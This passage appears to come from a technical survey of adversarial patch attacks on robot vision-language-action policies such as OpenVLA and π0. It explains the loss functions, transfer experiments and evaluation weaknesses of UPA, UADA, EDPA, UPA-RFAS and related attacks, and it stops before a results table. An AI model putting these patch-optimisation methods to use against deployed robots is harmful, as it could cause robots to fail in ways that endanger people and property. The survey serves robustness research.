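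An average would also let a patch lower the loss without changing the arm's movement. Suppose the correct forward value is 0.2, with no movement on the other two axes. If the patch leaves 55 per cent of the probability on that bin and moves 45 per cent to −1, the average is −0.34, so the cosine is already −1 and the loss is −0.43. The arm still moves correctly because the most likely bin is still the correct one. UADA's average has a similar weakness, but its loss reaches the minimum only when all the probability is on the farthest bin.

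UPA's loss doesn't depend on bins, so it could directly use the movement that a regression policy outputs. However, Li and colleagues ran UPA and UADA only on models with binned actions.

### Results on OpenVLA

In the published results, UPA patches made on LIBERO caused an average failure rate of 89.7 per cent, with a NAD of 14.5 per cent. Patches made on BridgeData V2, the real-robot recordings, caused an average failure rate of 70.7 per cent, with a NAD of 26.9 per cent. UADA patches aimed at the same three DoFs made every rollout fail in both cases. UMA, the baseline UPA was meant to improve on, also caused more failures than UPA, with rates of 99.5 and 78.8 per cent respectively.

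An earlier version of the study by Wang and colleagues reports lower or higher average failure rates depending on the patch, and its breakdown by suite shows where UPA was weak. The table compares those failure rates with the ones Li and colleagues measured using the released implementation.

| Test on OpenVLA | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch (Wang and colleagues) | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
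| UPA made on LIBERO, earlier version | 100% | 83.4% | 93.4% | 96.7% | 93.4% |
| UPA made on BridgeData V2, earlier version | 86.4% | 42.7% | 53.3% | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| UPA, run by Li and colleagues | 96.0% | 98.6% | 85.6% | 96.4% | 94.2% |

In the earlier version, the Object suite was the most resistant to both patches. On the Long suite, the BridgeData V2 patch raised the failure rate only 15 points above the rate without a patch. Li and colleagues, however, found Object the most vulnerable suite and Goal the most resistant. A suite's vulnerability therefore probably depends on the patch or its placement as much as on the tasks.

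The earlier version also explains a mismatch in the published study. In the published supplement, Wang and colleagues compare four settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which always sum to 1. The average failure rate was 86.5 per cent with $\alpha$ at 0.2, 90.5 per cent at 0.4, 89.4 per cent at 0.6 and 93.4 per cent at 0.8, the chosen setting. In the published main results, the average for that same setting is only 89.7 per cent. The earlier version contains an identical comparison, and its main results for the four suites average exactly 93.4 per cent. The team evidently remeasured the main results but not the comparison.

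The chosen setting's result changed by 3.7 points in the new measurement, more than its 2.9-point lead over the runner-up. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that 0.8 and 0.2 are the best values. It also doesn't include either term on its own, so it can't show whether the attack needs both.

### Why UPA breaks fewer tasks than UADA

With BridgeData V2 patches aimed at position, UPA's failure rate was 29 percentage points lower than UADA's, though their NAD was almost the same (26.9 and 27.7 per cent) and both attacks cover the same three DoFs. Neither average error size nor the choice of DoFs explains the difference.

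In the earlier version of the study, UADA minimised the reciprocal of the normalised error, so its gradient shrank as the error grew, as the gradient of UPA's distance term does. In the published version, UADA minimises the squared distance to the farthest limit. The table compares the results for BridgeData V2 patches, with failure rates averaged over the four suites.

| Loss and attacked DoFs | NAD, earlier | NAD, published | Failures, earlier | Failures, published |
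|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA, forward | 26.7% | 26.7% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| UMA, position | 23.8% | 23.8% | 58.5% | 78.8% |
| UPA, position | 26.9% | 26.9% | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| UADA, forward | 31.9% | 32.6% | 52.7% | 96.8% |
| UADA, position | 26.4% | 27.7% | 57.0% | 100% |

UADA caused slightly fewer failures than UPA when it used the reciprocal loss, but its failure rate rose by more than 40 points with the new loss. The evaluation also changed, from nine patch positions within a few pixels of each other in the earlier tests to one position per suite in the published ones, so not all of that rise comes from the loss. The failure rates of UMA and UPA rose by between 3 and 20 points, although their unchanged NADs suggest that the team retested the same patches. UADA's much larger rise still suggests that a reciprocal loss is a poor way to make a robot fail, which would make UPA less effective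 too.

Other parts of the explanation follow from the formula but remain untested. A very small reversed movement can satisfy UPA's objective, and a robot may recover more easily from a small movement in the wrong direction than from a full-sized one. If the loss uses averaged bins, some patches may also score well on recorded frames in which the robot would still have carried out the correct action. Testing these ideas would require knowing the angle between the patched and correct movements and how the errors are spread across frames. Wang and colleagues report neither, although UPA is designed to change that angle.

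UADA also does not always outperform UPA. On SpatialVLA, Li and colleagues measured an average failure rate of 43.6 per cent for UPA and 39.5 per cent for UADA, and UPA's rate was higher on all four suites, by 1 to 6 points. When Xiaofei Wang and colleagues made OpenVLA patches from only the first 40 frames of a task, the two attacks differed by at most about 4 points on every suite.

### The paths the arm takes

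Wang and colleagues describe the arm's behaviour under UPA as chaotic and irregular. In some rollouts the gripper left the camera's view altogether. They attribute this to the patch disturbing the policy's spatial perception, which keeps the arm moving away from its intended direction until the task fails. They plotted one rollout from each suite, with and without the patch. They point to a large departure from the normal path in the Spatial example, where the robot should have picked up a bowl beside a plate.

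Reversing the gripper's movement direction could carry it out of view. The correct direction always points towards the object, so reversing it at every step keeps moving the gripper away. Suppose the gripper starts 200 mm from an object and should cover 5 per cent of the remaining distance at each step. If every movement is reversed, the distance instead grows by 5 per cent per step and reaches about 530 mm after 20 steps. Once the gripper leaves the image, OpenVLA has no earlier frames to show where it went.

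The irregular part of the motion may come from the cosine, which depends only on the angle from the correct movement. If the correct movement is straight ahead, movements of equal size to the left, to the right and straight up all get the same score. Nothing in the loss keeps the error in the same direction from one frame to the next. Changes in direction would also weaken the attack, since the errors would partly cancel, but a few plotted paths can't show how often this happens.

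The team's trials on the UR10e arm used a UADA patch, so they provide no evidence about UPA on a real robot.

### The test on LLaRA

Wang and colleagues also tried their OpenVLA patches on LLaRA, a different VLA model, in the simulated manipulation benchmark VIMA. They pasted each patch into the top left corner of the image without optimising it further. VIMA has four difficulty levels, L1 to L4. The table gives the failure rates from their supplement.

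| Patch | Made on | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0% | 11.9% | 20.8% | 66.2% |
| UADA, forward | LIBERO | 15.0% | 18.8% | 27.1% | 71.3% |
| UPA, position | LIBERO | 15.9% | 19.1% | 28.8% | 71.1% |
| UADA, forward | BridgeData V2 | 16.3% | 27.2% | 28.5% | 76.1% |
| UPA, position | BridgeData V2 | 12.7% | 25.6% | 28.7% | 72.1% |

UPA raised the failure rate by an average of 6.5 points with the LIBERO patch and 7.6 points with the BridgeData V2 patch. UADA raised it by 5.8 and 9.8 points, respectively. UMA raised it by 5 to 9 points on average, so neither specialised loss gave a clear advantage on this model.

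The supplement's text attributes several of the highest rates to the wrong attacks. It attributes the 16.3 per cent on L1 to UPA made on LIBERO and the 27.2 per cent on L2 to UMA, but the table lists both under UADA made on BridgeData V2. It also attributes the highest rate on L3, 29.2 per cent, to UADA, but the table lists it under UMA made on LIBERO. The table is the same in both versions of the study, so its UADA figures probably come from patches made with the earlier reciprocal loss. The stronger published version of UADA may never have been tested on LLaRA.

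Wang and colleagues call these increases significant, but they report neither a random-patch comparison nor the number of trials for this test. Random noise alone raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by about 5 points in LIBERO, so an unfamiliar square in the corner could account for much of the effect on LLaRA. The set-up may also have protected the model. The tested configuration has "Oracle" in its name, which usually means that a system receives some correct information directly from the simulator. If that information included object positions, the patch had less opportunity to mislead the policy about where to move.

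## Patches that transfer between policies

UADA and UPA optimise their patches using the action that OpenVLA outputs, and on LLaRA these patches raised the failure rate by less than 10 percentage points on average. An attacker who does not know a policy's output format needs to target an earlier stage of the policy. The EDPA and UPA-RFAS attacks optimise patches to distort the image features, which are the vectors that the encoder and projector pass to the language model.

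These attacks use the clean frame as the reference, so they don't need the correct actions that UADA and UPA require. The drawback is that their loss doesn't measure what the robot does.

### The embedding-disruption attack

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* introduces EDPA (Embedding Disruption Patch Attack). The attack requires the image encoder's weights and the text embeddings, but not the language model's weights or the action output.

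Let $\mathbf p_i$ be the feature vector for square $i$ of the clean image, $\mathbf p'_i$ the vector for the same square when the patch is in view, and $N$ the number of squares. The main loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{patch}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf p_i,\mathbf p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(\mathbf p_i,\mathbf p'_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\cos$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ a constant. EDPA maximises this loss, which makes each clean vector less similar to its own patched version than to patched vectors from elsewhere in the image.

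OpenVLA's encoder divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of squares, and a patch 50 pixels wide touches at most 25 of the 256 squares. To raise the average by much, the patch has to alter the vectors of squares it doesn't touch, which it can do because the encoder mixes information between squares. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point about a loss of the same form in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*. They add that a weakness of such a loss is that it doesn't change if all the similarities fall by the same amount.

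EDPA's other loss compares the image vectors with the vectors $\mathbf w_j$ of the $M$ tokens in the instruction:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(\mathbf p_i,\mathbf w_j)-\cos(\mathbf p'_i,\mathbf w_j)\big|.$$

EDPA's second loss grows when the patch makes any part of the image match any word more or less closely. EDPA scales both losses to a similar size, weights the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, and updates the patch 50,000 times on batches of 16 LIBERO frames. OpenVLA failed under every weighting, but π0 failed more often as the weight of the first loss increased.

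"Model-agnostic" describes the method, not the finished patch. In the main tests, each victim's patches were optimised on its own encoder. The victims included OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues' regression version of OpenVLA. Because OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera, EDPA pastes a separate patch into each camera's image. One printed object could not reproduce this arrangement. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

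| Victim | No patch | Random noise | EDPA made on the victim | EDPA made on the victim's base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 75.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 23.9% |

More than half of π0's rollouts succeeded under EDPA, even though the attack had full access to π0's encoder. Tae and Lee's DRIFT, which distorts the policy's velocity output, made nearly every rollout fail, so π0 is not robust to patches in general. A plausible explanation for the difference is that EDPA changes many features that have little influence on π0's actions. The EDPA study instead suggests, without testing the idea, that pretraining on wrist-camera images made π0's encoder less dependent on third-person views of the arm.

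The last column is the closest EDPA comes to a transfer test, because the attacker has only the general model that developers later fine-tuned into the victim. Compared with random noise, these patches raised the failure rate by 28 percentage points for OpenVLA, 15 for OpenVLA-OFT and under 5 for π0.

Noise alone did considerable harm to OpenVLA, but the pattern may not be the reason, since covering part of the scene seems to be enough. In a similar test with patches at random positions, Pang and colleagues measured success rates of 68.8 per cent without a patch, 49.0 per cent with noise and 48.2 per cent with a plain grey square.

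EDPA depends less on having images of the right task. Patches made only from Spatial-suite images made every OpenVLA rollout fail on the other three suites. On those suites, OpenVLA-OFT failed in an average of 55 per cent of rollouts with the Spatial patches and 73 per cent with patches made for each suite. For π0, the figures were 48 and 52 per cent.

### The feature objective of UPA-RFAS

Lu and colleagues presented UPA-RFAS at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026. It optimises the patch on a single surrogate.

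Let $\mathbf z_i$ be the features of clean frame $i$ after the projector, and $\tilde{\mathbf z}_i$ those of the same frame with the patch. The feature objective, which the attack maximises, is

$$\mathcal J_{\text{tr}}=\|\tilde{\mathbf z}_i-\mathbf z_i\|_1+\lambda_{\text{con}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{con}}.$$

The first term sums the absolute changes in all the features. The contrastive term $\mathcal L_{\text{con}}$ has the same form as EDPA's main loss, but it compares whole frames in a batch rather than squares in one image. It rises when a clean frame becomes less similar to its own patched version than to the patched versions of other frames.

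Lu and colleagues use batches of two frames and set $\tau$ to 0.07. Suppose clean frame A has a similarity of 0.9 to its own patched version and 0.6 to the patched version of frame B. The contrastive loss for A is then 0.014. It stays at 0.014 if the patch lowers both similarities by 0.3, but rises to 1.64 if the patch lowers only the first, to 0.5. The contrastive term therefore rewards a patch that changes which frame the features resemble, while the distance term also rewards one that affects all frames equally.

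The team expects the contrastive term to concentrate the distortion in directions that the frames of a batch share, and expects these directions to transfer to other models. With two frames per batch, however, each frame is compared with only one other.

### Hardening the surrogate

Earlier work on image classifiers found that adversarial examples transfer better if the surrogate has itself been trained to resist attacks. Such training is very expensive for a large VLA model. Lu and colleagues imitate it by leaving the weights alone and changing the frames:

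$$\max_{\boldsymbol\delta}\ \mathbb E\big[\mathcal J_{\text{tr}}(\mathbf x+\boldsymbol\sigma^{\star},\boldsymbol\delta)\big],\qquad \boldsymbol\sigma^{\star}\in\arg\min_{\|\boldsymbol\sigma\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal J_{\text{tr}}(\mathbf x+\boldsymbol\sigma,\boldsymbol\delta).$$

For each batch, an inner loop holds the patch $\boldsymbol\delta$ fixed and takes eight steps to find a noise pattern $\boldsymbol\sigma$ that reduces the patch's effect on the features. The noise changes no pixel by more than 2/255 of the brightness range. An outer loop then holds the noise fixed and updates the patch 50 times to overcome it. This repeats for 2,000 batches, or 100,000 patch updates. The attacker discards the noise once the patch is finished.

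In the published description of the method, the noise is confined to the patch area in one place and covers the whole frame in another. Only the second version makes sense, because pasting the patch would overwrite any noise beneath it. The hardening may also be weak, because the noise is rarely tuned to the patch's current position. The inner loop computes the noise for one random patch position, but the outer loop draws a new position for every update.

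### The attention and text losses

During the outer loop, UPA-RFAS adds two losses aimed at the language model. Attention weights determine how much each word of the instruction draws on each part of the image. Lu and colleagues take these weights from the last two layers and scale them so that each word's weights over the image add up to 1. They keep the 30 per cent of text tokens that draw most heavily on the clean image, on the assumption that these matter most for the action. The attention loss, which the attack maximises, is

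$$\mathcal L_{\text{PAD}}=\mathbb E\big[d_{\text{patch}}-\lambda\max(0,d_{\text{non}})-\max\big(0,\,m-(d_{\text{patch}}-d_{\text{top}})\big)\big].$$

Here $d_{\text{patch}}$ is the attention that the patch area gains when the patch appears, $d_{\text{non}}$ is the total gain everywhere else, and $d_{\text{top}}$ is the largest gain at any single place outside the patch. The last term pushes $d_{\text{patch}}$ to exceed $d_{\text{top}}$ by a margin $m$ of 0.1.

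The middle term is almost redundant. Each word's attention adds up to 1 with and without the patch, so any attention the patch area gains is lost elsewhere, and $d_{\text{non}}=-d_{\text{patch}}$. The penalty is therefore zero whenever the patch gains attention, which the first term already rewards.

The text loss treats the patch as if it had a meaning in words:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PSM}}=\alpha\log\sum_{k}\exp(\hat{\mathbf v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf p}_k/\tau)-\beta\,\hat{\mathbf v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf t}.$$

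The vector $\hat{\mathbf v}$ is the average feature of the patch area, the $\hat{\mathbf p}_k$ represent short phrases such as "pick up" and "left", and $\hat{\mathbf t}$ represents the current instruction. Maximising this loss moves the patch's features towards whichever phrase is already closest and away from the instruction. If the instruction is to open a drawer, the patch's features might move closer to those of "put" or "right". The attack is still untargeted because the attacker doesn't choose the phrase.

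### The transfer bound

Lu and colleagues support the feature objective with a mathematical argument. Let $f_s$ and $f_t$ be the feature functions of the surrogate and the victim. They assume that a single matrix $A$ converts one into the other, apart from a residual $e$:

$$f_t(\mathbf x)=f_s(\mathbf x)A+e(\mathbf x),\qquad \|e(\tilde{\mathbf x})-e(\mathbf x)\|_2\le\varepsilon_E .$$

Subtracting the equation for the clean frame from the one for the patched frame gives $\Delta\mathbf g=\Delta\mathbf z\,A+\Delta\mathbf e$, where $\Delta\mathbf z$ and $\Delta\mathbf g$ are the feature changes in the surrogate and the victim. Multiplying by $A$ shrinks a vector at most to $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ times its length, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. The residual can cancel at most $\varepsilon_E$ of what is left, so

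$$\|\Delta\mathbf g\|_2\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta\mathbf z\|_2-\varepsilon_E .$$

If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.5, the surrogate's features move by 10 and $\varepsilon_E$ is 2, the victim's features must move by at least 3. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.05, the bound is −1.5, so the victim's features may not move at all. For the distance UPA-RFAS maximises, the sum of absolute changes, the bound also divides $\sigma_{\min}$ by the square root of the number of feature dimensions, which is 64 for 4,096 dimensions.

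To check the assumption, the team fitted a linear map from one model's features to the victim's on the same images. The map explained about 65 per cent of the variance in the victim's features (R² = 0.654). The residual is not small, since its typical size is √0.346, or 59 per cent of the features' overall spread. The bound also depends on how much the residual changes when a patch appears, which R² doesn't measure. If a patch affects the two models differently, $\varepsilon_E$ could be large even if the map fits clean images well.

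The UPA-RFAS paper also reports that the strongest correlations between the two feature spaces are close to 1, so some directions match very well, but $\sigma_{\min}$ depends on the worst-matching direction. A patch that distorted features only along the well-matched directions would transfer better than the bound suggests. But UPA-RFAS has no access to the victim, so its losses cannot identify those directions. The paper gives no values for $\sigma_{\min}$ or $\varepsilon_E$, so the guarantee remains hypothetical.

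Even a large guaranteed change in the victim's features would not guarantee a wrong action, because the bound ends at the projector, before the language model and the action output. A patch could greatly change the encoder's representation of the tabletop but leave the bowl's encoded position intact, and the arm would still reach the bowl.

### Transfer to OpenVLA-OFT

Lu and colleagues made one patch using the OpenVLA model fine-tuned for LIBERO's Long suite, and another using the original OpenVLA model and frames from BridgeData V2. As in Wang and colleagues' study, the results labelled "physical" come from LIBERO rollouts with the second patch.

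The victims were five OpenVLA-OFT models, one trained on all four suites and four trained on one suite each. The table gives average success rates over 400 rollouts, 100 per suite.

| Patch | All-suite model, LIBERO patch | All-suite model, BridgeData V2 patch | Separate models, LIBERO patch | Separate models, BridgeData V2 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.25% | 98.25% | 97.00% | 97.00% |
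| UMA, forward | 45.50% | 80.25% | 61.50% | 89.75% |
| UMA, position | 52.75% | 85.25% | 60.75% | 87.50% |
| UADA, forward | 41.25% | 73.00% | 61.00% | 87.75% |
| UADA, position | 41.25% | 65.00% | 61.25% | 84.50% |
| UPA-RFAS | 5.75% | 40.25% | 43.50% | 61.50% |

UPA-RFAS left the lowest average task success rate in all four settings. Its advantage appears only when the patch is transferred to another model. On the surrogate, it left success rates of 0.5 and 2.75 per cent, while the UADA position patches reduced success to zero.

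The fall in success rate from 98.25 to 5.75 per cent is the study's most striking result, but it comes from one patch and one victim model. The same network performed all four suites, so they do not confirm the result independently. The separate models still had a success rate of 43.5 per cent with the LIBERO patch, which shows how much the patch's effect depends on the victim.

The effect on the separate models also comes partly from a close match between surrogate and victim. The surrogate for the LIBERO patches had been fine-tuned on the Long suite. On the OpenVLA-OFT model trained on that suite, UMA, UADA and UPA-RFAS all reduced success to 3 or 4 per cent. On the other three suites, success averaged 57 per cent with UPA-RFAS and 80 per cent with UADA's forward patch, though on Goal the two were nearly equal, at 62 and 61 per cent.

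The transfer table has no random-patch control, but in the EDPA study, noise patches left OpenVLA-OFT with a success rate of 85.7 per cent. The BridgeData V2 patches from the older attacks left the separate models with success rates of 84.5 per cent or higher, so they may have done no more harm than noise. The comparison is rough because the EDPA study patched both cameras and its patches could cover objects, while Lu and colleagues chose positions that kept the objects visible.

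UADA's figures also vary greatly between studies. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made UADA position patches from BridgeData V2 and tested them on OpenVLA models fine-tuned for LIBERO. The average failure rate was 36 per cent, against 32 per cent for random noise. In Wang and colleagues' version of this test, every rollout failed. Fu and colleagues describe runs of 500 batches with 50 updates each, a quarter of the updates in the original, which may explain the difference. Stopping a baseline early makes a new attack look better, so UPA-RFAS's lead over UADA needs to be checked with an independent rerun.

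Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the BridgeData V2 patches partly to clutter, blur and perspective in the real recordings, which is plausible. They also say that smooth trajectories and mechanical redundancy help a real robot compensate for bad decisions, but this can't explain the difference because both sets of rollouts were simulated.

The appendix describes a test on a real robot. The team tried grasping, placing and manipulating an object, repeated the trials three times, and reports that the robot failed every time the patch was present, in every position tested. The appendix doesn't name the attacked policy, so it's impossible to judge how far the patch had to transfer. It also doesn't mention testing a random printed patch for comparison. If there were nine trials, nine failures would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 66 per cent.

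### Which parts of UPA-RFAS matter

Lu and colleagues removed one part of the attack at a time and tested the resulting BridgeData V2 patches on the separate OpenVLA-OFT models.

| Version of the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 61.50% |
| No inner loop | 62.25% |
| No attention loss | 62.50% |
| No text loss | 63.50% |
| No feature distance | 64.00% |
| No contrastive term | 70.75% |
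| Neither feature distance nor contrastive term | 85.75% |

With 400 rollouts, a success rate near 60 per cent has a margin of about 5 points either way. The first five rows are therefore indistinguishable, and the test gives no good evidence that the inner loop, the attention loss or the text loss helps. The feature objective clearly helps, since the attack was about as weak as UADA without it. The contrastive term and the feature distance seem to overlap, since removing either one weakened the attack much less than removing both.

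Another reason the attention loss may be redundant is that distorting the image features may be enough to attract attention to the patch. EDPA has no attention loss, but in the EDPA study, attention from the instruction still moved to the patch in both the first and last layers of OpenVLA. A random patch hardly changed this attention.

Oddly, the attack was weaker with only part of the text loss than with none of it. Task success was 61.5 per cent when the loss used both action and direction phrases, but 71.25 per cent with action phrases alone and 75.0 per cent with direction phrases alone. A poor choice of phrases may make the optimisation less effective, or separate optimisation runs may produce patches of very different strength. Repeated runs with the same settings would distinguish these explanations, but the study reports none.

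Patch size had a larger effect than most of the design choices. Task success fell from 79.75 per cent with a patch covering 3 per cent of the image to 61.5 at 5 per cent, 39.0 at 7 per cent and 20.75 at 10 per cent. The experiment had no random patches of the same sizes for comparison, so some of this drop may come from larger patches hiding more of the scene.

### Transfer to π0 and other designs

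π0 differs from OpenVLA in its underlying vision-language model, its training data and the way it produces actions. Lu and colleagues measured a success rate of 92.0 per cent without a patch. UPA-RFAS reduced it to 86.0 per cent with the LIBERO patch and 83.5 per cent with the BridgeData V2 patch. The best of the older attacks left it at 88.5 and 89.0 per cent respectively, and one UMA patch left it slightly above the rate without a patch.

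The team presents this as evidence that its design still works across very different models, but the effect is small. With LIBERO patches, the 2.5-point lead over the best older attack could be due to chance. Noise alone reduced π0's success by nearly 5 points in the EDPA study, so much of the 6 to 8.5 point drop here could come from having any unfamiliar square in the image.

A later test with a random control supports the same conclusion. *TAPDreamer* (2026) tested UPA-RFAS and UADA patches, made on their original surrogates, on FastWAM, a world action model (a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change). Success fell from 97.65 per cent to 76.55 with UPA-RFAS and 75.85 with UADA, but a random patch alone lowered it to 81.45. UPA-RFAS therefore lowered success by only about 5 points more than the random patch and had no advantage over UADA. FastWAM's own resistance may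 partly explain this. In *PASA-KV* (2026), versions of UPA-RFAS, UADA, UPA and TMA adapted to FastWAM still left success rates between 71.4 and 90.8 per cent.

Transfer seems to work best between policies with a common origin. Fu and colleagues optimised patches on OpenVLA to suppress the features of the real arm and give the patch arm-like features. The table shows the patches' average failure rates on UniVLA, which, like OpenVLA, comes from the vision-language model Prismatic-7B, and on CronusVLA, which uses several frames at a time and outputs continuous actions.

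| Patch made on OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| UADA, position | 18.4% | 12.7% |
| VLA-Hijack | 73.6% | 21.1% |

VLA-Hijack's headline result is an average failure rate of 61.6 per cent on models other than the surrogate. That average includes three OpenVLA models on which nearly every rollout failed, and the result on CronusVLA is much weaker. The study doesn't include UPA-RFAS or EDPA, so it can't show whether attacking the features of the arm works better than attacking features in general.

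Pang and colleagues directly tested how a common origin affects transfer by optimising patches only on the vision-language model that a policy was built on. The patches substantially reduced the success of some derived policies, but had almost no effect when robot training had greatly changed the shared features or when the policy used flow matching. Both conditions could help explain why small patches made on OpenVLA transfer poorly to π0.

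A much larger pattern can transfer between policies. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised the colours of a simulated 60 by 40 cm tablecloth on OpenVLA-OFT, then used it unchanged on π0 and π0.5. Their loss also compares features with and without the pattern, but these features come from the last layer of the language model, at the positions that produce the action. The table gives average success rates over the four LIBERO suites.

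| Tablecloth | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.75% | 94.00% |
| Plain | 75.75% | 92.75% |
| Random patterns of matched strength | 56.00% | 86.42% |
| Optimised pattern | 13.25% | 49.00% |

The random patterns rule out the possibility that any strongly patterned cloth would have done the same. On π0.5, showing the cloth only to the wrist camera caused more than twice the drop of showing it only to the main camera, and showing it to both did more harm than the two separate effects combined. The cloth differs from UPA-RFAS in its size, its surrogate, its presence in both views and the layer its loss acts on, so the experiment can't show which difference matters most. Two of these differences also appear in *One Patch, Many Policies*, which attacks features immediately before the action output and places its patches beneath task objects.

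## Patches made from the first frames of a task

UPA-RFAS restricts the attacker's access to the victim model, while Xiaofei Wang and colleagues restrict which images the attacker can use. In their setting, which they call partial observation, the attacker sees only the first $K$ frames of a rollout, computes one patch from them and keeps it in the same place for the rest of the rollout.

### What the attacker sees

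For each of the first $K$ frames, the attacker has the image, the robot's position and the action the policy chose. The patch first appears at frame $K+1$, when the arm is exactly where it would have been without an attack, and stays until the task succeeds or time runs out. The team tested $K$ = 10, 20, 30 and 40. Forty frames are 18 per cent of the time limit on LIBERO's Spatial suite and 8 per cent on the Long suite.

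Xiaofei Wang and colleagues present this setting as more realistic than that of UADA and UPA, the attacks by Wang and colleagues, which they describe as requiring the entire rollout. That isn't quite right, because UADA and UPA use recorded demonstrations, and the patches were tested in rollouts outside the optimisation. The BridgeData V2 patches used no LIBERO frames, yet every LIBERO rollout failed under the UADA position patch. An attacker who has the policy's weights and suitable public recordings may therefore not need to watch the victim robot. The short prefix matters more to an attacker who has no such recordings, or who wants a patch for one scene quickly.

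The attacker is also restricted only in which frames it can use. The team calls its attacker "gray-box", but it uses the model's attention maps to place the patch and the gradients to colour it. Access to gradients makes this a white-box attack in the usual sense. The team acknowledges that the method doesn't cover fully black-box policies.

The time needed to make a patch is another obstacle. Making one from 30 frames took 47 to 53 seconds on an H100 processor. At six steps a second, OpenVLA would take about 300 steps in that time, more than a Spatial task allows. A simulator can pause while the attacker computes the patch, but on a real robot the attacker would usually have to save it for a later attempt at the same task, especially if it has to be printed.

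### Placing the patch by attention

To place the patch, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues use OpenVLA's attention weights for frame $K$. They add the weights up over the model's attention heads and give each square of the 16 by 16 image grid the highest value it has for any word of the instruction:

$$S[i,j]=\max_{z}A_z[i,j],$$

where $A_z[i,j]$ is the attention from word token $z$ to the square in row $i$ and column $j$. They then slide a window of 3 by 3 squares over the grid and put the patch where the total is highest. There are 196 possible positions. The patch measures 42 by 42 pixels, or 3.5 per cent of the image, so it is smaller than the 5 per cent patches of the earlier attacks.

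Using only the latest frame worked slightly better than averaging attention over the whole prefix, with average failure rates of 81.0 and 77.7 per cent respectively at $K=30$. In a comparison covering all ten tasks of the Goal suite, attention-based patch placement caused more failures than random placement.

Part of this advantage may come from covering something the robot needs to see. In the team's pictures of unpatched runs, attention peaks on the objects in the instruction, such as the bowl or the book. A patch placed there could hide part of the object. Wang and colleagues chose their positions to avoid this. Even at random positions, a plain grey square cut OpenVLA's success by about 20 percentage points in Pang and colleagues' tests. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues didn't try a grey or random patch at the attended position, so their results don't separate the effect of the pattern from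 the effect of covering the scene.

### Shifting attention away from named objects

The first of the attack's two losses concerns the nouns in the instruction. For each noun $n$ and prefix frame $t$, the attacker computes a focus point $\mathbf f_{n,t}$, which is an average of the grid positions with the most heavily attended squares counting most. The attacker does the same with the patch in the image, which gives $\hat{\mathbf f}_{n,t}$, and minimises

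$$\mathcal L_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{n}\big\|\hat{\mathbf f}_{n,t}-\mathbf f_{n,t}\big\|^2 .$$

If the focus for "bowl" moves three squares across and four down, the squared distance is 25. The loss rewards a shift in any direction, so the attacker doesn't choose what the policy attends to instead.

The average position of attention can move while its peak stays in place. If the bowl is in column 4 and a patch draws 40 per cent of the weight to column 14, the average moves to column 8, although most of the weight is still on the bowl. In the four examples the team shows, the peaks did move, either to the background or to areas next to the patch. The team describes attention as a stand-in for the link between words and objects, and does not claim that it explains the policy's decisions.

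### Choosing a direction by curvature

The second loss is meant to make the arm's path bend sharply. The attacker first chooses a direction:

1. Draw 100 random directions, spread evenly over a sphere, and scale each to the length of a typical step.
2. Extend the recorded path from its last point in a straight line along each direction.
3. Fit a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through each extended path and find its greatest curvature.
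4. Keep the direction $\mathbf d^\star$ that increases the greatest curvature most, compared with the recorded path alone.

The patch then has to turn the policy's predicted movements $\hat{\mathbf a}_t$ towards that direction in all the prefix frames:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{traj}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{K}\cos\big(\hat{\mathbf a}_t,\mathbf d^{\star}\big).$$

The full objective is $\mathcal L_{\text{sem}}+12\,\mathcal L_{\text{traj}}$, and the attacker updates the patch for 50 iterations.

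A rough calculation shows which direction this procedure favours. If the arm moves in steps of length $s$ and then turns by an angle $\varphi$, three neighbouring points give a curvature at the turn of approximately

$$\kappa\approx\frac{2\sin(\varphi/2)}{s\cos^2(\varphi/2)}.$$

With 10 mm steps, the curvature is 0.09 per millimetre for a 45-degree turn, 0.28 for a right angle and 2.9 for 150 degrees, and it continues to rise steeply as the turn approaches a reversal. Among 100 random directions, the one closest to a reversal is typically within about 10 degrees of it. The procedure should therefore usually select a direction almost opposite to the arm's latest movement.

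This makes the attack similar to a targeted one. The attacker doesn't choose the direction, but the direction the formula produces stays the same for every frame, whereas the aim of UADA and UPA changes with the correct action. An arm that followed this patch perfectly would make one sharp turn and then travel in a straight line, which has zero curvature. The oscillations, overshoots and detours that the team describes would have to come from the policy partly correcting its course.

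On the Long suite, the patch usually turned the arm by 30 to 60 degrees at the first patched frame. At those angles, between 50 and 87 per cent of the step's length still went in the right direction. If the target direction was close to a reversal, the patch turned the arm only part of the way. The team gives no angles for UADA, UPA or a random patch, so it isn't clear how much the curvature loss adds to this first turn.

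### Results on OpenVLA

The team attacked four OpenVLA models, each fine-tuned on one LIBERO suite. They ran every task 100 times, for a total of 1,000 rollouts per suite. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

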